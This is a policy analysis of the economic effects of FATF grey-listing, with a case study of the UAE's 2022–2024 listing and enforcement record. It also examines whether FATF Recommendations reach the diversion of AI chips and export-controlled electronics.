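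Lagarda and Verastegui use regression discontinuity in time, a method that uses only data from around the date a listing is published. They fit one trend line to inflows in the four quarters before the listing and another to inflows in the quarters from the listing onward, giving the most weight to the quarters nearest that date. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at the listing date. Long-standing weakness in a country's banks can't explain a sudden gap, because the banks were weak both before and after the listing.

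Their central results, in percent of quarterly GDP, are:

| Flow | Around a listing (double machine learning) | Jump at the listing date | Jump at removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank inflows | −1.75 | −1.25 | +0.76 |
| Capital inflows | −2.27 | −1.43 | +0.86 |
| Capital outflows | +1.78 | +1.23 | −0.80 |

Across their methods, Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, with a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 points at the listing date. Capital outflows also rose, though this result was less consistent. The currency-trading data were too noisy to add much.

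The drop at the listing date held up in several tests. Lagarda and Verastegui randomly reassigned listings to other FATF meetings 500 times, and the false dates produced gaps close to zero. Changing the number of quarters on each side of the listing date barely changed the estimates. Leaving out countries that the FATF had listed more than once reduced the drop in capital inflows only from 1.43 to 1.29.

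These estimates are less precise than they look. The drop in bank inflows is based on 14 listings, and the drop in capital inflows on 34. The 2.6% at the top of the range comes from a regression with so many control variables that only 847 observations had complete data. The same regression with controls only for country and date gave a fall of 0.4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

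The paper also reports 12,846 observations for capital inflows, although 86 countries over 100 quarters can yield at most 8,600. Its list of past listings omits Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates. If the analysis treated them as unlisted, the comparison between listed and unlisted countries would be slightly less accurate. These problems don't overturn the finding that inflows fall, but they are a reason not to rely on the estimates to the second decimal place.

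Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that bank and capital inflows recover only 40 to 70% of their earlier drop after a country leaves the list. They suggest that banks pay a fixed cost to rebuild a correspondent relationship and return more slowly than they left. Their payment data fit this explanation, since the number of counterparties sending money to a listed country fell after listing and recovered gradually around the time it was removed.

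The range of 40 to 70% comes from comparing central estimates, so it understates the uncertainty. For capital inflows, the standard error on the recovery implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.6% of GDP. The estimated drop was 1.43% of GDP, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no recovery to a complete one. The evidence for bank inflows is even weaker.

If capital flows recover only partly, some of the loss is permanent, or at least long-lasting, and reform after listing can't undo it. Governments would then have more reason to avoid being listed and less reason to work towards removal once they are. That would support the view that the threat of listing has more effect than the listing itself.

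### What the percentages mean in dollars

A hypothetical trading economy with an annual GDP of $400 billion produces $100 billion a quarter. If its inflows fell by 1% of quarterly GDP, it would lose $1 billion, or 0.25% of annual GDP, in one quarter, and $4 billion, or 1% of annual GDP, if the fall lasted four quarters. A reader who takes "7.6% of GDP" to mean annual GDP will therefore overstate a one-quarter loss fourfold.

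The estimates compare as follows, treating the FDI figure as a share of annual GDP:

| Estimate | Reported fall | Loss per quarter | Loss if it lasted a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farias and de Almeida, FDI only | 0.3–0.4% of annual GDP | $0.3–0.4 billion | $1.2–1.6 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, at the listing date | 1.43% of quarterly GDP | $1.4 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, around a listing | 2.27% of quarterly GDP | $2.3 billion | $9.1 billion |
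| Kida and Paetzold, one quarter either side | 4.84% of quarterly GDP | $4.8 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Kida and Paetzold, three quarters either side | 7.55% of quarterly GDP | $7.6 billion | $30.2 billion |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, especially for Kida and Paetzold. Their quarterly plot of inflows shows a sharp fall at listing and then a quick rebound, perhaps because investors overreacted at first. The loss for a full year would then be well below four times the loss in the worst quarter.

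Lagarda and Verastegui also publish annual figures, which are easy to misread as the loss from a full year on the list. They convert the fall of 2.27% of quarterly GDP into 0.52% of annual GDP, or about $2.1 billion for this economy. The annual percentage is lower because it averages over every year for all the countries that were ever listed, including the years they spent off the list. Only about 23% of the GDP in that average fell in listed quarters, and 23% of 2.27 is 0.52. For a full year on the list, the $9.1 billion estimate is more relevant, though the loss may fade.

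The 15 to 16% fall that Morse found doesn't fit in the table because it is a share of what banks already owe. A 15% fall would be $6 billion if the economy's banks owed $40 billion abroad, but $120 billion if it were a financial centre of the same size whose banks owed $800 billion. Collin and colleagues found a 7 to 10% fall in the number of payments, and converting that to dollars would require knowing how large the missing payments were.

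If a country receives $9 billion less from abroad, its GDP will fall by less than that, because it may borrow more at home, draw on its reserves or put off some investment. The warning that South Africa could lose up to 3% of GDP was about output, so it can't be tested against these estimates of inflows.

Even so, the smaller sums look large compared with what a transit hub could earn from diverted chips. If local middlemen kept a tenth of the value of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, they would make $250 million over two years. A government that had to choose between that business and $5.7 billion of foreign capital would readily choose the capital, but the FATF does not currently make governments choose.

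### Why the size is so uncertain

The weak controls that get a country listed may also deter investors. Researchers can account for weaknesses that stay constant by comparing a country with itself over time, but it is much harder to separate the effect of listing from the effects of other problems that begin at about the same time. Greece was listed in February 2010, just as its debt crisis was driving investors away. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute much of the crisis's effect to the listing.

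Statistical controls might not separate the effect of grey-listing from the effect of other bad economic news. Greece is in Kida and Paetzold's sample for at least some of their estimates, and they measured domestic conditions with a lag of four quarters. For Greece's listing in early 2010, their model would therefore have used conditions from early 2009, before the worst of the news. More than 20 countries joined the list in the same month as Greece, so the effects of anything else that hit vulnerable economies at that time could also be mistaken for an effect of listing.

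Banks can also act before the announcement, which biases the estimates the other way because the change measured at the listing date excludes earlier changes in flows. At least 27 weeks pass between the evaluators' visit and the meeting that discusses their report, and people in the country often know how the visit went. Kida and Paetzold saw money leaving a few quarters before listing, which suggests that some residents were better informed than foreign investors. When Lagarda and Verastegui moved their test from the official listing to the first public announcement, the estimated drop in bank inflows grew from 1.25 to 1.55% of quarterly GDP.

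Evaluation may affect an economy even if no listing follows. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny used the different dates on which the FATF evaluated countries to estimate the effect of stronger anti-money-laundering policies. Trade between pairs of countries fell by 4%, mainly in goods that are easy to use for laundering, and it fell less when the two countries' policies became more alike. FDI rose by 8%. This result and the fall in FDI that Kida and Paetzold found could both be right, because investors may favor a country that tightens its rules but avoid one that the FATF has just named as deficient.

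Lee and colleagues also found that FATF assessments increased the detection of money-laundering cases by 37%, with no measurable effect on fraud or on drug and human trafficking. This is better evidence on enforcement than a count of new laws. The result is discouraging for chip diversion, though, because the authorities found more laundering without any visible change in the underlying crimes. A transit hub's government might also notice that the 4% loss of trade comes from the reforms, so completing an action plan would not necessarily restore it.

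Money may also shift to channels that the statistics don't cover. The figures that Lagarda and Verastegui used largely omit informal transfer brokers and cryptocurrencies. Kida and Paetzold looked for hidden flows in "net errors and omissions", the item that statisticians use to make a country's international accounts balance. It rose slightly when a country was listed, but too little to explain the fall in recorded inflows. Kida and Paetzold concluded that most of the decline was genuine.

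None of these studies can distinguish lawful money from criminal proceeds. If some of the missing inflows were criminal proceeds, the FATF would count their loss as a success. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that a loss this large must fall partly on lawful business. That seems right, since trade and ordinary investment use the same banking channels as criminal money.

### Which countries lose most

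Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that emerging and developing economies lose about twice as much in capital inflows, relative to GDP, as advanced ones. Around a listing, capital inflows fell by 2.46% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.16% in advanced ones. Bank inflows fell by 2.09% and 0.90%, respectively. The pattern at the listing date was similar.

Openness made a smaller difference. Capital inflows fell by 2.56% of quarterly GDP in countries that trade heavily and by 2.06% in those that trade less. They fell by 2.49% in countries with few restrictions on moving capital and by 1.93% in more closed ones. Both differences are in the direction Morse's account predicts.

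Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam are emerging economies that trade heavily, so they resemble the countries with the larger losses. Malaysia's economy is also roughly the size of the hypothetical one above. A loss of about 2.5% of quarterly GDP would cost an economy that size about $2.5 billion, enough for its central bank and business associations to complain loudly.

The effect on Singapore is much harder to predict. Its economy is extremely open, which suggests a larger loss, but it is also rich, which suggests a smaller one. The estimate for advanced economies is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 2.4% of quarterly GDP to a gain of 0.1%. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the average for all countries. Very few rich countries have ever been listed. Greece and Israel are among them, but neither is much like Singapore.

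Percentages of GDP may also be a poor measure of the harm to a financial centre. Much of the money that enters Singapore soon leaves for other countries, so inflows can change by a large share of GDP with little effect on local shops or factories. A drop would mainly hurt the banks and fund managers who earn fees on that money. They are a smaller group than a whole country's borrowers, but Singapore's government listens to them.

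A rich financial centre could face higher costs even if capital stayed. In the Federal Reserve paper *Clean Money, High Costs?*, Stebunovs (2025) used worldwide data on the cost of cross-border payments. He found that money-laundering risk raised costs more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement, even though the advanced economies had less of that risk. He argues that strict supervision pushes banks to charge risky customers for the risk they bring instead of spreading the cost over everyone. The paper covers laundering risk in general, not grey-listing, so it can't be used to estimate how much a listing would raise Singapore's costs.

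## The United Arab Emirates, listed from 2022 to 2024

Of the countries the FATF has grey-listed, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is probably the most like Singapore. It is rich, Dubai is a large financial centre, and many of the goods that arrive in its ports are soon re-exported. During its two years on the list, the UAE was also one of the routes by which Western electronics reached Russia despite export bans. Its listing is therefore about the closest historical case to a direct test of whether FATF pressure reduces the diversion of controlled goods.

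The UAE completed its action plan, but shipments of the electronics continued. Emirati banks later pulled back from some Russian business, but by then the United States had threatened to punish banks that handled it.

### Good laws and few cases

Evaluators visited the UAE in July 2019, and their findings appeared the next year in the FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United Arab Emirates* (2020). On paper the country did well. It was compliant or largely compliant with 34 of the 40 Recommendations, and partially compliant with the other six. Its effectiveness ratings were much worse. It got one "substantial", for prosecuting terrorist financing, six "moderates" and four "lows". The low ratings were for:

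- **International cooperation.** The UAE gave other countries very little formal legal help, considering how much foreign criminal money it was exposed to. Foreign governments complained of long delays and unanswered requests.
- **Company ownership.** The country had 39 company registries, many of them in free zones competing for business, and they differed widely in how carefully they checked who owned a firm.
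- **Money-laundering cases.** Police and prosecutors did not routinely go after the kinds of laundering that mattered most in the UAE.
- **Proliferation sanctions.** Many firms told the evaluators that they would simply close a sanctioned customer's account. That could mean handing the money back instead of freezing it.

The UAE had ten weak effectiveness ratings, four of them low, and the FATF's test for listing was nine weak ratings with at least two low. It was far from failing on its laws, with six partial ratings when the threshold for that round of evaluations was 20 (it has since fallen to 15). Only one of the six, for terrorism sanctions, concerned a core Recommendation. The case is useful because most of the evidence that listing works concerns new statutes, while the UAE already had most of the statutes and had to show that it used them.

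The UAE had prosecuted few money-laundering cases. Between 2013 and 2018 the authorities identified 282 cases. Prosecutors investigated 224 of these, brought 50 prosecutions and won 33 convictions. That is about eight prosecutions a year in one of the world's busiest trading and banking centres. Dubai accounted for only 17 of the prosecutions, which the evaluators found "particularly concerning".

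The same authorities prosecuted 92 people for terrorist financing between 2013 and 2019 and convicted 75 of them, so they evidently could build a financial case when the state made the crime a priority. A shortage of skilled investigators may have been part of the problem with money laundering, but priorities probably mattered more.

The evaluators also criticised the police and the financial intelligence unit for making too little use of customs data. A customs service that shared its records more freely might well notice odd shipments of electronics. But the evaluators' worries and recommendations were about cash, gold and precious stones crossing the border.

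### A long warning and a listing anyway

The UAE then had an observation period in which to improve. *UAE to be placed under FATF observation* (2020), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, put this period at a year, while Alhosani, in *UAE*, gives 16 months. The FATF extended its deadlines by four months at the start of the pandemic, which probably explains the difference.

Several of the best-known reforms came before the grey-listing. The government set up an Executive Office to coordinate work against money laundering in February 2021, and Dubai announced a specialised court for financial crime that August. Investment International wrongly lists both among the reforms made after the UAE joined the grey list. In November 2021 the FATF raised the country's ratings for terrorism sanctions and proliferation sanctions from partially compliant to fully compliant.

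The FATF listed the UAE on 4 March 2022 even though it judged that the country had dealt with more than half of the main recommendations from 2020. It also credited the UAE with a working system for targeted financial sanctions and a much better record on confiscating criminal money.

The threat of listing had therefore led the UAE to create new institutions, but not to produce enough results to avoid being listed. Starting from eight prosecutions a year, the UAE could hardly have built a record of complicated cases in 16 months. Singapore and Malaysia would have the same difficulty if evaluators found their enforcement as weak, even if their civil servants drafted new rules quickly.

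The action plan had seven items. The UAE had to:

1. send more requests for legal help to other countries, and prove it with statistics and case studies;
2. make sure that estate agents, gold dealers and similar businesses shared an understanding of the risks they faced;
3. get banks and those businesses to file more and better reports of suspicious transactions;
4. work out in more detail how criminals could misuse companies;
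5. give the financial intelligence unit more resources to pursue high-risk laundering, including foreign criminal proceeds and laundering through trade;
6. show a sustained rise in effective investigations and prosecutions of different types of money laundering;
7. find and combat sanctions evasion, and help private firms to understand it better.

None of these items mentions export controls. The fifth is closely related, because trade-based money laundering and electronics smuggling both often involve false invoices. But a money laundering investigator checks whether a shipment disguises criminal money, and could clear a chip trader whose money is clean and whose cargo is real.

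The UAE could complete the seventh item of the plan without stopping any shipments to Russia. The plan ties the item to guidance on targeted financial sanctions, which the FATF's standards require only for terrorism and weapons proliferation, largely on the basis of United Nations resolutions. The UN has not sanctioned Russia over Ukraine, and Russia can veto any resolution to do so. The UAE never adopted the American and European sanctions as its own law.

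### What happened to enforcement

Emirati officials reported that penalties rose during the listing, from about 76 million dirhams in 2022 to more than 249 million in 2023 (a dollar is worth about 3.67 dirhams). Penalties have risen further since. According to Emirates 24|7's *UAE records strong AML/CFT/CPF performance in 2025* (2026), which gives the government's own figures, supervisors imposed 384 million dirhams of penalties on financial and cryptocurrency firms in 2025 and another 160 million on businesses such as estate agents and gold dealers, a total of about $148 million.

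The same indicators compare 2025 with 2024, when the UAE was on the list for less than two months:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering cases opened by law enforcement | 646 | 942 |
| Intelligence packages sent to investigators | 233 | 428 |
| Foreign requests for legal assistance | 492 | 516 |
| Foreign requests for extradition | 446 | 559 |
| Foreign requests to the financial intelligence unit | 1,261 | 1,522 |
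| Companies with no ownership information on file | 4,038 | 336 |

The 942 money-laundering cases are about 20 times the yearly average for 2013 to 2018. The two counts may use different definitions of a case, and the indicators don't include the number of cases that reached court. In the earlier period, 18% of identified cases led to a prosecution. At that rate, 942 cases would lead to about 167 prosecutions in one year, more than three times the UAE's total for all six years from 2013 to 2018. Even if the definitions changed considerably, some improvement seems very likely.

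The numbers also kept rising after the FATF removed the UAE from the list, which is some evidence that the reforms were not only for show. If they had been, the government would probably have relaxed, as Uganda's apparently did after it left the list in 2017. But the UAE also had a reason to keep up its efforts because its next evaluation was due in 2026. Figures for 2028 or 2029, after that evaluation, would be a better test.

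The record on foreign crime is less convincing. The number of foreign requests for help doesn't show how often the UAE agreed to them. Other governments may have asked more often because they had begun to get answers, or because more suspects had moved to Dubai. The action plan covered requests that the UAE sent to other countries, which the 2025 indicators don't include.

Confiscations raise a similar doubt. *الإمارات تعزز منظومة النزاهة المالية بمجهودات استثنائية خلال 2025* (2026), an article in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on the official annual report, puts total confiscations in 2025 at 4.26 billion dirhams, or about $1.2 billion. Only 28.3 million dirhams of that, less than 1%, was counted as foreign, although the evaluators had named the proceeds of foreign crime as one of the country's main risks. The true share could be higher, because some of the "domestic" total may involve crimes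 committed abroad, but a figure this low suggests that the UAE still rarely seizes money for other countries.

That weakness would matter for chips, because an American prosecutor pursuing diverted servers needs a foreign government to hand over bank records and company files, and sometimes to extradite people. A country can triple its fines on estate agents without improving this kind of cooperation.

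### Removal, and a longer wait in Brussels

By 2023 the UAE had few technical faults left to fix. The FATF's *The United Arab Emirates' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2023) shows that, after another round of re-ratings, the country was compliant or largely compliant with 39 of the 40 Recommendations. In October the FATF agreed to send a team to verify the reforms, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE onsite visit confirmed during FATF Plenary in Paris* (2023). Such a visit is normally the last step before removal from the grey list.

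The FATF removed the UAE from its grey list on 23 February 2024, together with Barbados, Gibraltar and Uganda, and congratulated all four on their "significant progress" (The National, *UAE removed from Financial Action Task Force grey list after reform progress*, 2024). The UAE had been on the list for just under two years.

The European Commission's decision to add the UAE to the European Union's high-risk list took effect in March 2023, a year after the FATF's listing. For about half of the FATF listing, therefore, the EU did not require its banks to apply extra checks to Emirati business. When the FATF removed the UAE, The Express Tribune (2024) noted that the EU still classed it as high-risk, and the UAE stayed on the EU's list long afterwards.

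In March 2024 the Commission proposed to follow the FATF and take the UAE off its own list. The European Parliament, which can veto such changes, did so in April. Members objected to the removal of the UAE, Gibraltar and Panama, partly because they said the UAE was helping Russia evade sanctions. The Commission tried again in June 2025, soon after the EU began trade talks with the UAE. This time the objections failed in Parliament, and the removal took effect that August, almost 18 months after the FATF's.

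The dispute is the closest the case comes to the use of a money-laundering list to press a country over trade. The Parliament kept the UAE on a list with legal force partly because of concerns about Russia. But it set no export conditions for removal, and the Commission's second attempt to remove the UAE succeeded without a public promise on exports. Members who had opposed the removal suspected that the trade talks had more to do with it. A listing gives a government little reason to change its export policy if it can get off the list without doing so.

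### Money kept arriving

There is little sign in the Emirati figures that listing drove capital away. Foreign direct investment rose from about $21 billion in 2021, before the listing, to $23 billion in 2022 and $31 billion in 2023, according to the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. Total bank deposits grew by about a quarter between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, from roughly 2 trillion dirhams to 2.5 trillion. House prices in Dubai rose by about 20% in 2023.

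Two other developments may have hidden any cost of the listing. One was the rise in oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Brent crude, the usual benchmark, averaged about $30 a barrel more in 2022 than in 2021. The UAE was pumping around 3 million barrels a day, so its output was worth about $33 billion more over the year, before subtracting the oil used at home.

Russians were also moving their money to the UAE, which let them open businesses and buy property when much of Europe was closing to them. The EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris, estimated from leaked property records that Russians had bought about $6.3 billion of finished and unfinished Dubai property after the invasion. That figure excludes deposits, company funds and new residents' spending.

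Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that grey-listing reduces the average country's capital inflows by 2.27% of quarterly GDP. For the UAE, with an economy of about $500 billion, that would be $2.8 billion a quarter, or roughly $11 billion a year. The extra oil value alone was about three times as large. Oil revenue is not foreign capital, but a boom of this size attracts investors and increases bank deposits. The UAE could therefore have suffered an average loss and still reported record inflows.

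Investment jumped again after the UAE was removed from the list, to about $46 billion in 2024. The listing may have been holding investors back, but a fast-growing economy with low taxes could also explain the increase, and the data can't separate the two explanations. A careful comparison with Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which also sell oil and gas but were not on the list, would help somewhat. It would not account for the Russian money, much of which went to Dubai for reasons that don't apply to Doha or Riyadh.

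The government still worked hard to get off the list. It brought in senior ministers, sent officials to foreign capitals and kept publishing statistics. With no visible loss of capital, it had little economic reason to hurry, so reputation was probably a large part of the motive. Dubai sells itself as a safe place to keep money and competes with places like Singapore and Zurich. This fits the argument that stigma alone can put pressure on a government. It also suggests that Singapore's government would care about a listing even if it hardly affected the country's banks.

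### Electronics for Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain and their allies banned exports of chips and many other electronics to Russia. The bans mattered militarily because the Russian weapons that Ukraine recovered from the battlefield contained many Western components. The bans also created an opportunity for traders in countries that hadn't joined them, including the UAE.

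The Free Russia Foundation, an opposition group in exile, found in Russian customs records that the UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia rose about sevenfold in 2022, to nearly $283 million. Exports of microchips rose from $1.6 million to $24.3 million. Elizabeth Rosenberg, then an assistant secretary at the US Treasury, gave a much smaller figure in March 2023, saying that Emirati companies had sent Russia more than $5 million of American goods subject to US export controls in about half a year. Her figure is smaller at least partly because the $283 million covers electronic parts from every country, including many that no American rule restricts.

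These are small sums by the standards of AI hardware. The UAE's recorded microchip exports to Russia for all of 2022 were worth about 5% of the servers that allegedly went to China in three weeks through the Super Micro channel. A government that wanted to stop AI servers would also have an easier job than one looking for missile parts. A missile needs a few cheap chips that fit in an envelope, whereas an AI server weighs as much as a person or more and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Failure to stop missile parts therefore doesn't prove that stopping servers is hopeless, but it does show that the grey list did little to make the government want to try.

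In 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, the UAE replaced its law on exports of sensitive goods. The new law gave the authorities the power to control items with both civilian and military uses, and the UAE had an agency to run the system. But it had not decided to treat Western electronics bound for Russia as a problem, and the pressure to do so came from outside the FATF.

The main events on each side were:

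| Date | Money-laundering controls | Trade with Russia |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2022 | FATF lists the UAE | Western governments ban exports of chips to Russia |
| January–March 2023 | EU listing takes effect | US Treasury officials visit and then complain publicly; the US and Britain sanction MTS Bank |
| September–October 2023 | FATF agrees to the final visit | US, EU and British officials visit together to ask for tighter controls |
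| December 2023 | | US threatens sanctions on foreign banks that support Russia's war industry |
| February–March 2024 | FATF removes the UAE | Emirati banks suspend some accounts linked to Russian trade |

Brian Nelson, the Treasury's most senior sanctions official, toured the UAE, Oman and Turkey around the end of January 2023. He warned that businesses and banks dealing with sanctioned Russians could lose access to G7 markets. Seven months later, American, European and British officials went to the UAE together to press for action on chips and other components with military uses. In September 2023, Bloomberg reported that the UAE was considering restricting re-exports of such goods to Russia.

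Less than two months after the joint visit, the FATF decided that the UAE was ready for its final inspection. Many of the governments that had just complained about the electronics are FATF members, but their complaint did not delay the decision. This was not improper, because the UAE had completed the seven items and the FATF would have broken its promise by adding an eighth at the end. But it meant that the UAE could succeed in the FATF process while governments were still worried about the electronics that same autumn.

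Direct pressure sometimes worked quickly. The Emirati central bank licensed MTS Bank, a Russian lender, to operate in Abu Dhabi while the UAE was on the grey list, so the listing evidently did not prevent the approval. The US and Britain sanctioned MTS Bank on 24 February 2023, and five weeks later the central bank cancelled the licence and ordered the branch to wind down.

Something similar happened on a larger scale after December 2023, when President Biden signed an order allowing the US to punish foreign banks for handling payments for Russia's military suppliers. A bank that lost its dollar accounts would be in serious trouble, whoever its customers were. By March 2024, Reuters was reporting that banks in the UAE, Turkey and China had tightened their checks, and that two big Emirati banks had suspended accounts linked to Russian trade. The FATF had removed the UAE from the grey list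 a month earlier, which suggests that the listing was not what made the Emirati banks careful.

Turkey was also on the grey list at the time, and it too became an important route for electronics to Russia. Both countries let the trade grow while they were listed, and banks in both became much more cautious after the American order threatened them directly. China and Hong Kong, which were not on the list, sent Russia far more chips than either country.

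The FATF's pressure may still have helped indirectly. Emirati banks had spent two years hiring compliance staff and improving their company ownership records, so they could probably respond to the American order faster than in 2019. The government may also have wanted to please countries that would vote on removing the UAE from the list. Nobody has measured either effect, and both depend on another government first asking for action on the goods themselves. Washington has since asked for security promises before letting the UAE buy AI chips, which is again a direct bargain outside any FATF plan.

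### What the critics objected to

GRIP's *UAE removed from FATF money laundering, terrorism financing watchlist* reported that anti-corruption groups criticized the FATF's 2024 decision to delist the UAE. Transparency International was among those who doubted that the country had changed enough. The critics' main complaint was that Dubai remained a comfortable place for corrupt officials, fugitives and sanctioned businessmen to keep their money, whatever rules the authorities had changed.

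Some of the strongest evidence came out three months later, when journalists from more than 70 outlets published *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation based on leaked property records. They found alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of Dubai homes. Because the records were mostly from 2020 and 2022, they are good evidence that the problem was serious when the FATF listed the UAE, but weaker evidence that it was still as serious two years later.

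Swissaid, a Swiss development charity, estimated that about 435 tonnes of gold left Africa undeclared in 2022, the first year of the listing, and that over 90% of it went to the UAE. Gold is a better comparison with chips than property is, because somebody has to carry it through customs. The action plan also covered gold dealers. If smuggled gold still arrived in such quantities, one shouldn't expect the listing to have had much effect on goods that the plan never mentioned. However, a single early year is not enough to judge the whole effort, and the UAE has since tightened its rules on where refiners may buy gold.

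Emirati officials respond to criticism by pointing to the rise in enforcement cases and penalties. They describe the country as a trusted partner in the fight against financial crime and say they are committed to lasting reform. On Russia, they have said that the UAE has clear procedures for dealing with sanctioned people and monitors exports of goods with military uses. Their reply about money laundering is stronger than their reply about exports, mainly because they support it with figures. The government publishes how many estate agents and gold dealers it inspects, but it doesn't regularly publish how many shipments of controlled electronics it stops.

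The US has continued to sanction firms in the UAE. In January 2025 it sanctioned seven Emirati companies over their links to the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two sides in Sudan's civil war. In March it restricted exports to about 80 organisations, mostly in China but some in the UAE. In June it sanctioned a network that allegedly moved money for Iran through front companies in the UAE and Hong Kong. These announcements are a poor measure of the amount of illicit trade, since they depend on what American officials decide to look for. But they suggest that a year after the UAE's removal from the grey list, it was still fairly easy to set up an Emirati company and use it for business that the US was trying to stop.

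### The next evaluation

The FATF is due to evaluate the UAE again. Its *Global Assessment Calendar* gives June 2026 as the possible date for the evaluators' visit and February 2027 for the meeting that discusses their report. The FATF runs the evaluation jointly with MENAFATF, its regional partner for the Middle East and North Africa. The UAE holds MENAFATF's presidency this year, according to AML Intelligence (2026). That is a little awkward, but the presidency rotates, and the FATF's other members will also have to accept the report.

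The government has been preparing for the evaluation and passed a new money-laundering law in 2025. In early June 2026 the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, chaired a video meeting where officials reviewed the evaluation and the work of the teams involved. Emirates 24|7's *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026) reports that he praised them for keeping the work going "despite regional challenges". The head of customs and port security also attended.

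The evaluators will have far more cases to examine than their predecessors did in 2019, and the low ratings for money-laundering prosecutions and company ownership seem most likely to improve. The rating for international cooperation is harder to predict because the UAE confiscates so little foreign money. If the results are bad enough, the country will normally get about a year to fix the problems, so a second listing is very unlikely before 2028.

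## Whether the FATF's rules cover chip diversion

The UAE was able to leave the grey list while electronics still flowed to Russia because its action plan did not cover export controls. None of the FATF's 40 Recommendations requires a country to have export controls, so a transit hub could comply with all of them without stopping any diverted AI chips.

The FATF's rules cover chip diversion indirectly, when someone commits an ordinary crime in the process, such as lying to a manufacturer about who will use its servers. The Recommendations also cover proliferation financing, which is the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The US government defends its chip controls partly by pointing to weapons, but the text of the Recommendations mostly doesn't support treating payments for diverted chips as proliferation financing.

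### Recommendation 7 follows names, not goods

Recommendation 7 requires countries to implement the targeted financial sanctions that the UN Security Council has ordered over the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. Once the Council lists a name, countries must act without delay, ideally within hours. Evaluators use Immediate Outcome 11 to judge how well countries implement these sanctions (FATF, 2025).

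Whether a payment raises a problem under the FATF's Recommendation 7 depends much more on who is involved than on the goods. The FATF's June 2025 study *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* reports that wigs and false eyelashes made up nearly 60% of North Korea's exports to one neighbouring country in the first half of 2024. UN sanctions allow companies to buy them, but the North Korean firms that make them answer to entities on the UN list, so the money may reach someone whose funds should be frozen. A payment for wigs can therefore raise a problem under Recommendation 7, while a payment for restricted AI servers raises none if nobody on the UN list is involved.

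Chinese AI companies and universities are very unlikely to join that list, because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can block additions. Some are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales to them, but Recommendation 7 doesn't apply to national lists.

The UN Security Council sometimes restricts goods as well as finance. Its sanctions on Iran, for example, ban arms deals and freeze assets. Recommendation 7 covers only the financial restrictions. Since it doesn't cover even the UN's own bans on goods, it doesn't cover an American ban on selling chips to China.

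Security Council Resolution 1540 comes closer to imposing a general duty to control exports. It requires all countries to keep weapons-related materials from terrorists and other non-state groups, partly through export controls. But the FATF treats the resolution's obligations as separate from Recommendation 7, and a Chinese cloud company buying data-centre chips bears little resemblance to the threat the resolution addresses.

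Failing on both Recommendation 7 and Immediate Outcome 11 wouldn't be enough to get a country grey-listed, and poor ratings on them are too common to single out a transit hub. By April 2025, evaluators had rated 89 of 194 countries (46%) non-compliant or only partially compliant with Recommendation 7. Only 16% of countries had a high or substantial rating on Immediate Outcome 11, though the share was 45% among the FATF's own members.

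### Iran is covered again

The June 2025 study described North Korea as the only country under UN sanctions of this kind, but that stopped being true about three months later.

The UN's financial sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme expired in October 2023 under the 2015 nuclear deal, but the deal's "snapback" clause allowed its members to bring UN sanctions back if Iran broke its commitments. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The FATF's *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, issued in October 2025, confirmed that six older resolutions were again within the scope of Recommendation 7 and that evaluators were assessing whether countries applied it. Britain alone restored 121 designations of people and entities, according to the UK Government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran*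 (2025).

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's 15 members voted for it. The experts had never started work because the UN Secretary-General's proposed members did not win approval. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions remain in effect. Russia regards the snapback as illegal. It also argues that the resolution behind the nuclear deal expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council has no Iranian nuclear issue to discuss, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

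A bank in Singapore or Malaysia therefore has more names to check than it did in early 2025. If a diverted AI server went to a listed Iranian entity, Recommendation 7 would clearly cover the payment. The added names do not extend the rule to diversion to an ordinary Chinese buyer. The dispute may also make the Iranian part of the rule hard to apply evenly, since a government that shares Russia's view could refuse to enforce sanctions that FATF evaluators expect it to apply.

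### The duty to assess risks

The FATF's Recommendation 1 already required countries to assess their risks of money laundering and terrorist financing. In October 2020 the FATF extended it to proliferation financing (FATF 2012, amendment history). Countries, banks and certain other businesses must now assess the risk that someone will breach, fail to apply or evade the sanctions in Recommendation 7, and act to reduce it.

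This duty has the same limits as Recommendation 7 and doesn't extend to weapons-related trade in general. In the June 2025 study, the FATF wrote that proliferation financing risk under Recommendation 1 refers "strictly and only" to failures or evasion of the sanctions covered by Recommendation 7. A bank therefore has to consider whether a customer buying servers might be a front for a listed North Korean company, but this rule doesn't require it to consider whether the customer is a front for a Chinese AI lab.

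Many governments have made little progress even with the narrow version. Nearly half of the countries that answered the FATF's questionnaire for the study did not check whether they had weaknesses that proliferation financiers could exploit. Another six concluded that they had none. Some of their reasons were sensible, such as having no trade with sanctioned countries, but the FATF pointed out that evaders often work through intermediaries in third countries. The risk has also become harder to assess since a Russian veto in 2024 ended the work of the UN's experts on North Korea, whose twice-yearly reports many governments had relied on.

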